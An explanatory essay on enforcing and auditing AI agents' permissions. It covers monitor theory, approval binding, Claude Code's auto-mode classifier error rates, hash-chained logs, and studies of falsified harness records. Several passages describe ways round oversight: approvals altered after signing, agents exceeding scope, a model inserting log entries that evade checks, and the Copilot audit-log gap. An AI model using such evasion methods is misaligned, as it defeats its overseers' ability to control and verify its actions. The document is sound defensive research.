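Settings that control access to files and devices have no field for an order number, an amount or the person the agent is acting for. Schneider calls the vocabulary of operating systems a "coarse basis" for describing the least access a program needs. Rules written in that vocabulary can often only approximate what the operator wants, but a rule written for a particular application can refer to refunds and orders.

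System permissions also don't reflect the purpose of a task. In the test environment of *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, agents run commands in a container without administrator rights. In one example, the agent should read a bug report and suggest a patch, so any change to a file goes beyond the task. Other tasks require the agent to change files, so the paper defines the necessary authority separately for each task. A program called a broker examines each command before it runs, and afterwards checks for changed files, new processes and access to sensitive locations. The later check can reveal changes that were not apparent from the command.

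A sandbox makes cruder distinctions than a check on individual commands, but it leaves fewer ways around them. The agent can't reach a file outside the permitted folders, whether it tries a text editor, a script or a command new to the broker.

In the table above, the agent can reach the payment system directly, so it could use a stolen or leftover credential to bypass the policy engine. The shop can prevent this by limiting the sandbox's network access to the gateway's address, so that every refund from inside the sandbox has to pass through the gateway. The sandbox then enforces complete mediation, and the policy engine makes the finer decisions about orders and amounts.

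### What a monitor can enforce by stopping an agent

Schneider also established a limit on what any monitor of this kind can do. He considered monitors that watch a single run step by step and halt it when the next action would break a rule. Such a monitor knows what has happened and what is about to happen, but it can't see the future or compare the run with other possible runs. Any rule it enforces must therefore have three features:

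- Each run complies or fails on its own, without comparison with other runs.
- A run that has broken the rule cannot become compliant later.
- Every violation occurs after a finite number of actions.

Rules with these features are *safety properties*, which are often summarized as "nothing bad ever happens". Let P be the set of runs that comply with the rule, and let σ be any run. Then P is a safety property if

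σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

Here σ[..i] is the first i actions of the run, and τ is any continuation. In words, every violating run reaches a point after which no further action by the agent can bring it back into compliance.

The shop's gateway refuses a call but lets the agent continue, which is less disruptive than halting it. Schneider notes that adding this option does not widen the class of enforceable rules.

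He describes such rules as *security automata*, machines that change state as actions occur. For the rule that the agent may use G-118 only once, the machine has two states, "unused" and "used". A refund citing G-118 moves it from "unused" to "used". The "used" state has no transition for another refund citing G-118, so the monitor blocks the call. A limit on the total refunded per order works the same way, with the running total as the state.

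A monitor that can only stop an agent can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing it, but the seller can still stop without providing it. Similarly, if the shop requires the agent to pay every granted refund eventually, no finite delay breaks the rule, because the agent could still pay later. If the monitor halted the agent, the refund would never be paid.

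Checking some rules also requires comparing runs. Suppose the shop forbids its agent from letting a customer's name affect the size of a refund. A single refund of 40 dollars doesn't show whether a customer with another name would have received 60. Schneider gives the same reason why monitors can't precisely enforce a ban on information flowing from one place to another.

But a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the unwanted influence. The gateway could withhold names from the agent, though the agent then couldn't greet customers by name. If names also appear in email addresses or complaints, the gateway would have to remove them there too.

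### Two rules about time

A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it can't enforce all of them. Schneider pointed out that it can't enforce a deadline measured in seconds, because it can't stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built this limit into the theory by separating *controllable* actions, which a monitor can prevent, from *only observable* ones, such as a clock tick, which it can notice but not prevent.

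They illustrate the difference with a pair of rules about logins and deliveries, and similar rules work for refunds. Suppose that after the bank rejects a refund, the agent must wait three hours before trying again on the same order. The gateway can't prevent the rejection or control the clock, but it can enforce the rule, because the agent can break it only by making a refund call too early, and the gateway can refuse that call. If the bank rejects a refund at 10:00, the gateway blocks a new attempt at 11:30 and allows one at 13:05.

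Now suppose the shop adds a duty to its permissions, requiring the agent to pay every granted refund before the grant expires. G-118 expires at 18:00. At 17:59 the agent has not paid, but it has not broken the rule because it could still pay in time. It has made no call for the gateway to refuse, and stopping it would guarantee a violation. If the refund is still unpaid at 18:00, the agent breaks the rule without taking any action.

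Both are safety properties in the ordinary sense, because nothing the agent does after retrying too early or missing the deadline can undo the violation. Basin and colleagues use a stricter condition: a violating run must become irreparable at an action the monitor can prevent, rather than one it can only observe. The too-early refund meets this condition, but the missed deadline does not.

The theory also requires the monitor to return a decision on every query. A crashed policy engine cannot do this, so a rule that is enforceable in theory may go unenforced during an outage. A fail-closed gateway still enforces the ban on early retries during an outage because it refuses all refunds, but it also blocks refunds that the rule would have allowed.

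An operator can sometimes find out in advance whether a rule is enforceable. Basin and colleagues proved that a program can decide this for any rule that a machine with finitely many states can express and, if so, generate a monitor that enforces it. No program can decide enforceability for every rule in the broader class known as context-free languages.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

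*Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, as well as stopping the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that these monitors, called edit automata, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

Edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties by holding actions back while appearing to carry them out. Suppose the agent must send the customer an explanation with every refund, and the two can go out in either order. A refund without an explanation breaks the rule, but a later email repairs the breach, so the rule is not a safety property. An edit automaton can hold the refund until the agent has written the email and then release both, so the refund never goes out if the agent doesn't write the email.

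The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal properties*. Under these rules, an infinite run complies exactly when it keeps returning to a compliant state. The class includes every safety property, as well as rules for transactions that a program must complete as a whole.

A rule might require an agent to eventually close every ticket it opens. In a busy shop, the agent may always open the next ticket before closing the last one, so it could eventually close each ticket without all of them ever being closed at once. A monitor that held back the agent's work until all tickets were closed would hold it back forever, even though the agent was following the rule.

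Holding actions back also has practical limits. A monitor can't hold back an email and still get a reply to it. Similarly, if the agent needs the payment reference P-3391 for its explanation to the customer, the monitor can't supply the real one until it releases the refund. The shop would have to let the agent write the email with a blank for the reference.

The monitor could insert an action to avoid missing the deadline, paying G-118 itself at 17:55, but it would need the payment credential. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor may lack the secret keys an action requires. If the shop gave it the credential, the program that limits refunds could also issue them. It would be harder to test and more attractive to attack, and it still could not meet the deadline if the bank's system was down.

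### Rules left to the log

For some rules, then, the shop has to look at what happened afterwards. These are examples:

| Rule | Why the gateway cannot guarantee it | What a reviewer compares |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays each granted refund before the grant expires | The clock breaks the rule without any call | Expired grants and the payments in the log |
| Every accepted refund reaches the customer | The bank acts after the gateway has forwarded the call | The log and the bank's statement |
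| A customer's name does not affect the refund | One run gives no basis for comparison | Refunds for similar complaints |
| The agent makes no payments outside the gateway | The gateway does not see them | The bank's statement and the decision records |
| Refunds stay within what the manager meant by "late parcels" | Nobody has turned her meaning into a complete rule | The instruction, the ticket and the refund |

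Some of these are easier to settle from a log than others. The dates show whether a refund was overdue, but judging whether a name influenced a refund requires many similar cases. Even then, the reviewer sees only the refunds that were made, not the ones that other customers would have received. The manager and the reviewer may also disagree about what the manager meant.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of a breach could replace elaborate prevention. Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in easily but has to damage the cabinet, so the next legitimate user will notice. They observed that computer systems rarely used this approach, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the record. The approach works for the shop only if the agent can't change the log and someone reads it.

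The harm must also be repairable. If a review at 18:30 finds that the agent never paid G-118, Marsh can issue a new grant and the customer gets her money a little late. If the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, the shop can use the log to see what was lost but can't get it back. Where a mistake would be permanent, the shop is better off replacing a rule it can only check afterward with a stricter one that the gateway can enforce, such as a ban on all email attachments, even though this will sometimes block legitimate work.

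## What an approval proves

Suppose the agent asked Marsh in a chat window whether it could pay the refund, and she clicked "Approve". The software then created a permission, grant G-118, and wrote a log entry, "14:05, D. Marsh approved refund". An auditor in December has only the log entry.

Marsh's click gave the agent permission to issue the refund, so the refund has to match what Marsh approved. The log entry is a record of that click and is accurate only if it matches what Marsh did. If the harness wrote the entry although nobody clicked, the entry is false and the agent had no permission. An auditor who treats the word "approved" in the log as the permission itself will miss this, because any program that can write to the log can write that word.

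Answering a permission prompt can also change the rules for later commands. In many coding agents, choosing "always allow" instead of "yes" permits the current command and adds a standing rule for later ones. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also let outside services that answered its prompts change existing rules and even delete prohibitions. Claude Code did not record the author of each rule, so an operator who later found a prohibition missing could not tell whether a colleague or an answer to a prompt had deleted it.

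### A click in the agent's window and a grant from a server

When the harness both displays the question and receives the answer, a fault in the harness can produce a "yes" that nobody gave. The IETF's AIMS draft therefore does not count a confirmation in the agent's own interface as authorization until the agent ties it to a grant from the authorization server. For example, the server can send the request to Marsh's phone and issue the grant once she approves it there. The auditor can check that grant with the server, but can check a click in the chat window only against the harness's own record.

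In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) set two conditions that an approval must meet to protect anything. Someone who has taken over the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. They examined ten software frameworks for running agents and judged that none produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

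Using a phone may matter less than keeping the confirmation separate from the agent. In their experiments, a second device provided no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's own computer. However, that confirmation is reliable only if nobody has compromised the computer, and it leaves no signature for an auditor to check.

### Approving 150 dollars and paying 510

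Suppose the agent asks to refund 150 dollars on order 5541, Marsh agrees, and the agent pays 510. Whether the payment exceeds her permission depends on what the approval specifies.

| What the approval names | Does it cover a refund of 510 dollars on order 5541? |
|---|---|
| The refund tool | Yes, and a refund on any other order |
| The refund tool and order 5541 | Yes |
| The refund tool, order 5541 and 150 dollars | No |

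With either of the first two approvals, the records are consistent, and only Marsh's memory of the screen suggests that anything went wrong. European payment rules address the same problem. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the payer must see the amount and the payee, and that the code the payer enters must be linked to both and become invalid if either changes.

An approval should fix every argument that changes the action's effect. For a refund, these include the order, the amount, the currency and the account that receives the money. The wording of an internal note can usually vary.

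Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that enforces this. It puts the tool call into a standard form, Δ, and hashes it to get a short fingerprint, h = H(Δ). Marsh's phone would sign a message that commits to h, and the gateway would run only the call it had stored. Because H(refund, 5541, 150) differs from H(refund, 5541, 510), her signature for the first call would not be valid for the second. In four of the eight existing frameworks where the researchers could measure this protection, the call could still be changed after approval.

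But a signature does not show what Marsh read. If the agent writes the description on her screen, she can read "150 dollars" and sign for 510. The researchers tested this with 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks at first, and 98% when trusted software built the description from the call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The experiment had no human approvers, so it does not show how many such attacks Marsh would catch.

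### Effects that the arguments do not show

The arguments of a refund call almost entirely determine its effect. A command that starts another program is harder to approve because its effect also depends on what that program does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The permission check allowed exactly that command, but the tool also overwrote a source file. In a second case, a database update that the user had requested also deleted three tables.

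In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared 111 stored approvals with traces of what ran. In 40 cases, the approval's explicit fields did not cover every effect. The number fell to 17 when the researchers also considered what the commands mean. An approval can name a command word for word without describing what a script run by that command does.

Whether a request is safe can also depend on the agent's earlier steps. A user might permit an agent to email an auditor but forbid it to send raw invoice data. If the agent has copied that data into a report, a request to send the report looks harmless. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the approval screen displayed.

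| What the approval screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The gain from rearranging the facts is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Decisions also took longer with the fuller screens, from a median of 16.3 seconds with the short description to 33.2 with the last version. People using the last version still approved about one unsafe request in four.

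### How carefully people answer

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company ran an experiment to find out what people do when a command is dangerous.

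Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in *auto mode*, which answers permission prompts in the user's place.

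The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Both allowed the other 110. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much less likely a command is to be dangerous once a reviewer has approved it. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous and a reviewer approves all 990 safe ones. At the testers' average rate, she would also approve eight or nine of the dangerous ones, so the share of dangerous commands would fall from 1% overall to about 0.9% among those she approved. At the classifier's rate, it would fall to about 0.1%.

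The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous. Anthropic reported no false-alarm rates for this experiment and was also arguing for its own product. But the gap between 143 and 937 is too large for these problems to explain fully, and the decline over a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue.

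Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Many people respond to fatigue by turning the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information to judge the command.

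### The classifier that replaces the click

Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Since version 2.1.283, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode uses a classifier to check an agent's actions. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without a check, and so do edits to files inside the project folder. Most other actions go to the classifier. Its fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software prompts the user.

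The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. As a result, the classifier often can't check facts. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, nothing in the classifier's input shows whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

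Unlike the shop's policy engine, the classifier usually has no record of grants to consult, so it infers from the conversation whether the user has agreed. It is instructed to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but read too much into something the user had said. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not mentioned overwriting the project's shared history. Anthropic calls such statements "approval-shaped evidence".

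Delegation between agents makes it harder to tell what an approval proves. When one agent assigns work to another, the instruction appears to the second agent's classifier as a user message, so the task looks fully authorized. Anthropic therefore runs an extra check when the first agent hands over the work.

A log entry that auto mode allowed an action is thus a decision record, showing that a model judged the user to have agreed. That judgment can change from one run to the next. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code's classifier three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. They also found that OpenAI's Codex, whose checker rates authorization and risk separately, approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized and medium-risk. Its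 stated reasons for 15 of the 16 cited limited or reversible effects, which are irrelevant to whether the user had given permission.

### Why one test found 17% misses and another 81%

Published error rates for auto mode vary widely.

| Test | Actions to block | Missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, overeager actions from employees' sessions | 52 | 17% | 0.4%, on a separate set of 10,000 ordinary calls |
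| Outside stress test, all actions | 142 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Outside stress test, only actions the classifier saw | 91 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, same actions with the scope stated | 24 | 8% | 2% |

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the stress test, which used 128 requests for routine technical work, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files. Many were deliberately vague. A request to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets might match several jobs, only some of which the user could cancel. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and a fixed rule determined which targets were permitted.

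Direct file edits, which the classifier never examined, account for 51 of the 115 misses and explain part of the gap. Excluding them lowers the miss rate only to 70.3%, so most of the gap has another cause.

The two sets of actions were very different. Anthropic's 52 came from real sessions, and a person had already recognized each one as a problem, either an employee who refused it or someone who flagged it later. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make the boundary hard to find, and they say their rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic's figure is also imprecise, since nine misses in 52 give a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

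Yang and colleagues discovered that the boundary was so hard to find because the checkers were being graded against an authorization record that nobody had given them. The team reran the 128 tasks in November 2026 with newer versions of three products, which attempted a total of 143 out-of-scope actions. Of these, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. One request asked the agent to delete old files without mentioning that it could delete only the user's own.

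When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, Claude Code's classifier missed 8% of the same actions, compared with 67% in a repeat without the rules. It also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the three agents repeated the full tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The added rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than a user's own instructions usually are.

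For an operator, the 17% rate is the better guide to work like that of Anthropic's employees, and the higher rates are a warning about tasks whose limits nobody has written down. In Codex and Qwen Code, a stronger checker model from the same company missed slightly more than the weaker one.

### One refund at a time or a bounded batch

Suppose twelve customers complain about late parcels and the shop wants Marsh to approve their refunds. She could answer twelve prompts, or she could issue one grant that expires at 18:00. The grant would allow up to twelve refunds, one per order, of at most 60 dollars each and 500 dollars in total, and only for parcels that the carrier recorded as late.

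The second option meets the requirements Kodathala and colleagues set for a delegated grant. Such a grant must match every argument the user approved, except those it explicitly leaves open within a bound, and it must limit the number of uses and expire. G-118 is the simplest case because it leaves no argument open and allows only one use. If the agent chooses badly under the batch grant, the shop loses at most 500 dollars, whereas a click on "always allow refunds" sets no limit on the loss.

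*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that every method in commercial use for reducing prompts either widens what the agent may do unasked or relies on a correctly configured sandbox. A bounded batch also widens the agent's freedom to act unasked, but Marsh can see by how much before she agrees. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people examine a larger proposal more closely than a single command, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

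The scripted-day study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives reason for caution about deciding in advance. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task, while participants who first set standing rules blocked 97 of 245, or about 40%. The second group set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision, and when the prompts came they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the first group.

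Fewer prompts therefore did not make people more careful. But the rules in that study had no limits on amount or number, and the day was too short to show the decline that Anthropic saw after 50 prompts. The study is stronger evidence against vague standing rules than against batch approvals with a limit.

Individual approval makes most sense for rare actions with serious effects. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer who otherwise uses auto mode but checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure, and another who checks each code review before it goes out to colleagues. Anthropic chose which customers to present, but dividing actions this way is sensible. Marsh could approve small refunds on late parcels as a batch and decide separately on any refund above 100 dollars.

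The log should distinguish the two kinds of approval. If a customer in the batch later asks who approved her 45-dollar refund, the accurate answer is that Marsh approved up to twelve refunds of that kind and the agent selected hers.

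## How actions are logged, and who writes the log

A refund passes through several programs, and each can keep a record. The harness wrote entry L-80412, but the company that runs the model, the shop's gateway, the operating system and the payment system could each have recorded the same 240-dollar refund.

### Five places to record a refund

| Place | What its record can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
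| Model provider | The harness's requests to the model, and the call the model wrote | Whether anyone carried out the call |
| Harness | The task, the call, its arguments and the result | Whatever the harness drops or gets wrong, and the steps inside a script the agent runs |
| Gateway | Each call that passes through it, with exact arguments | Calls that take another route, and what the bank does afterwards |
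| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | The order number and the sum, if the connection is encrypted |
| Payment system | The payment, its amount and its recipient | The customer's complaint, and usually the reason for the refund |

If the agent writes and runs a script that issues three refunds, the harness may log a single command. The operating system can record that the script started and connected to the gateway, and the gateway can record the three refunds and their amounts.

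An outside record is of limited use if actions can bypass it. Zhao requires any claim that an operator logs every action to be backed by an independent record that every relevant action must reach. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm sends all external email through a mail gateway, which computes its own fingerprint of each attachment. An auditor can compare that fingerprint with the one in the agent's log to check whether the agent sent the file it listed. Zhao also advises the firm to have the gateway record which program sent each email. Otherwise, the auditor might be unable to tell the agent's emails from an employee's.

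Comparing records also requires a shared identifier, such as the payment reference P-3391, which both the harness and the payment system can store.

### What a hash chain detects

Once an entry exists, the shop needs to know that nobody has changed it. A *hash chain* gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its fingerprint, H is the hash function that computes each fingerprint, and || means joining two values end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

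Real fingerprints are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that divides a number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The log contains three refunds, and h_0 is 00.

| Entry | Refund in dollars | Number to hash | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 040 | 00040 | 40 |
| 2 | 240 | 40240 | 82 |
| 3 | 060 | 82060 | 95 |

Suppose an intruder later changes the second refund to 140 dollars. Dividing 40140 by 97 leaves a remainder of 79, which doesn't match the 82 in the log. If the intruder replaces 82 with 79, the third fingerprint should be 05, but the log has 95. The intruder can change that to 05 too, and the whole chain will then verify. But its last fingerprint will differ from any copy of 95 that somebody kept elsewhere.

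A hash chain therefore protects against someone who can rewrite the whole file only if the latest fingerprint is also kept where that person can't change it. The operator can give a copy to another party, for example, or have a public service timestamp it. The hash function also has to be much stronger than this toy one, which still gives 82 when 240 is changed to 337. Designers of real hash functions try to make such matches impossible to find in practice.

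If someone deletes the third entry, the shortened log ends at 82 and still passes verification. Only a person who kept the 95, or who knows there were three entries, can tell that one is missing.

Even an outside copy doesn't help if the harness never logged the 240-dollar refund. The harness would chain the refunds of 40 and 60 dollars, giving fingerprints of 40 and 96, and any later copy would match them. The log would have *integrity*, because nobody changed an entry after the harness wrote it, but not *completeness*, because one action has no entry. The chain would also verify if the harness logged a 400-dollar payment as 40 dollars.

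The draft European standard on AI logging, part of which appears in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, defines integrity broadly, as the "property of accuracy and completeness". A hash chain provides integrity only in the narrower sense that changes to recorded entries can be detected, so a buyer who reads that a product guarantees log integrity should ask which meaning the supplier intends. The AIMS draft's requirement for tamper-evident audit records does not ensure completeness either because, as Zhao points out, no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody recorded.

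### What harnesses leave out of their own records

*Hearsay*, the September 2026 study by Dai and colleagues, examined how far someone who was not present can rely on a harness's record. None of the sixteen frameworks it audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only an append-only log written by the framework itself, in one case with a checksum.

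A language model carried out the audit and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company gave the same verdict on fifteen frameworks and partial credit to the sixteenth. Human reviewers checked other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then added a hash chain to the record kept by one harness, aider, and made the harness falsify that record. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check because the harness computed each hash from whatever it had written.

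Harnesses also left events out of their logs even without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several calls in one reply, or a call with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the log was missing tool calls but looked complete.

SWE-agent had not carried out the refused calls, so no completed action was missing from these records. But a reviewer looking for attempts at forbidden actions could have missed these calls. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

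### Whether a careful reader would notice

Dai and colleagues also tested whether readers could spot an alteration. They copied 115 records of coding runs and altered each copy once, by removing an item, adding a false one or changing a detail, such as making a failed test appear to pass. Three models and a panel of twenty people judged the copies.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
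|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude and DeepSeek missed about half of the alterations. Gemini caught most of them, but it also flagged two in five clean records, so an auditor could not rely on its warnings. These rates apply to careful alterations, made with a method the researchers had refined until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, did no better than chance at picking out the altered copies.

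An omitted reply was even harder to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged as unfaithful 7 of the 14 records that omitted a reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 records with an omission and 11 of the 14 honest ones.

Using the records, the same models identified the fault in a program in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less from the final code alone. But when labelling its own citations, each model overstated the share that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who uses a model to review logs should therefore not treat the model's confidence in a passage as independent support for that passage.

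### A second writer

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a *second writer*, a program outside the harness that keeps its own log of the same run. Their program recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started, and every file that changed.

Two mechanical checks then compared the ledger with the harness's record. The first searched for ledger items missing from the record, to detect omissions, and the second searched for record items with no counterpart in the ledger, to detect inventions and changes.

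The best-controlled test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed every rule before the first run. The harness could not write to the ledger, and its only network connection ran through the recording program. The checks detected 64 of 66 alterations. The check for inventions and changes flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, all for tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

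False alarms were a bigger problem in an earlier test. The checks found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, they also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which the harness records but never sends back to the model. After the researchers added exemptions for such cases, only one false alarm remained. An operator who uses these checks on an unfamiliar harness should expect to make similar adjustments.

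The ledger has to record activity on the computer as well as the model's traffic. In one experiment, the researchers changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached the model or the ledger, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the false result. But the ledger had also stored the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs where a failing result was altered, and it produced no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

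The team also gave a model the rules and asked it to insert false items that the checks would miss. The checks caught newly written text in all 65 attempts. Repeating a genuine sentence from the record got past the original check in all 35 attempts, because that check tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence. The researchers then changed one line so that each ledger item could match only once. The revised check caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from the cline harness.

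The study covers five coding harnesses and fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each. All the work was in a sandbox, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a payment at a bank. A false final tool output can also go undetected, because the ledger has only its exit code.

The method also assumes an honest operator, since anyone who controls the ledger could rewrite it. A copy held by someone else would reveal the changes. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly.

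The shop already has two systems that could keep a second log of refunds, the gateway and the payment system. Their records can serve as a check on the harness if the harness can't edit them and somebody compares the entries.

### Files that Copilot read without an audit entry

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search and summarize a company's files, had a logging gap in 2025. Normally, when a user asked for a summary of a file, Microsoft's audit log recorded that Copilot had read the file for that user. On 4 July, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that this record was sometimes missing. He found that he could cause the gap by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer.

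Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that the trick worked on any file and that the gap could also occur by chance. An employee about to join a competitor could have used the trick to collect documents unnoticed. Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the problem a year earlier.

According to Pistachio, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August, but had no plans to tell customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports the same behaviour and describes the result as an empty log entry. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists the flaw as fixed, with no direct harm reported. Pistachio had a commercial interest because it was developing a product feature that used these logs, but Microsoft's decision to fix the flaw supports Pistachio's account.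 The absence of reported harm is weak evidence that nobody misused the flaw, because an investigator would have needed the missing log entries to find out.

Microsoft deliberately logs this kind of access as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access by the user, so when the Copilot entry was missing, the customer had no ordinary entry to fall back on. The entry was missing when Copilot left out the link, which suggests that the log depended on what Copilot put in its answer. If the file store had written an entry whenever it released a file, the wording of the request probably would not have mattered.

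A second gap affected records of changes to the agents themselves. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes four administrative actions that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log in September 2025, although Microsoft's documentation said it logged them. Someone with editing rights could remove an agent's login requirement, turn off the recording of its conversations and publish the changed agent without creating an audit entry. An auditor would have had trouble establishing who was allowed to use the agent at the time.

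Microsoft reproduced the problem and fixed it, and all four events appeared in an October retest. By November, two were missing again, and in March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the fault. Knowles found the gaps by performing each action, waiting a day and searching for its entry. Any operator can run the same test, and repeating it regularly would catch a gap that comes back after a fix.

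### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screened its job applicants probably would be.

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, or to monitoring by the provider after release or by the organization that uses the system. The article specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. These logs must record the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

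For other systems, Article 12 doesn't expressly require a log to record every action, link actions to permissions or have a second writer. A log that only the harness writes could satisfy the article's wording.

The Act also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems, according to Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*. An organization that keeps logs for only six months may have none left to check if a customer complains in the seventh month.

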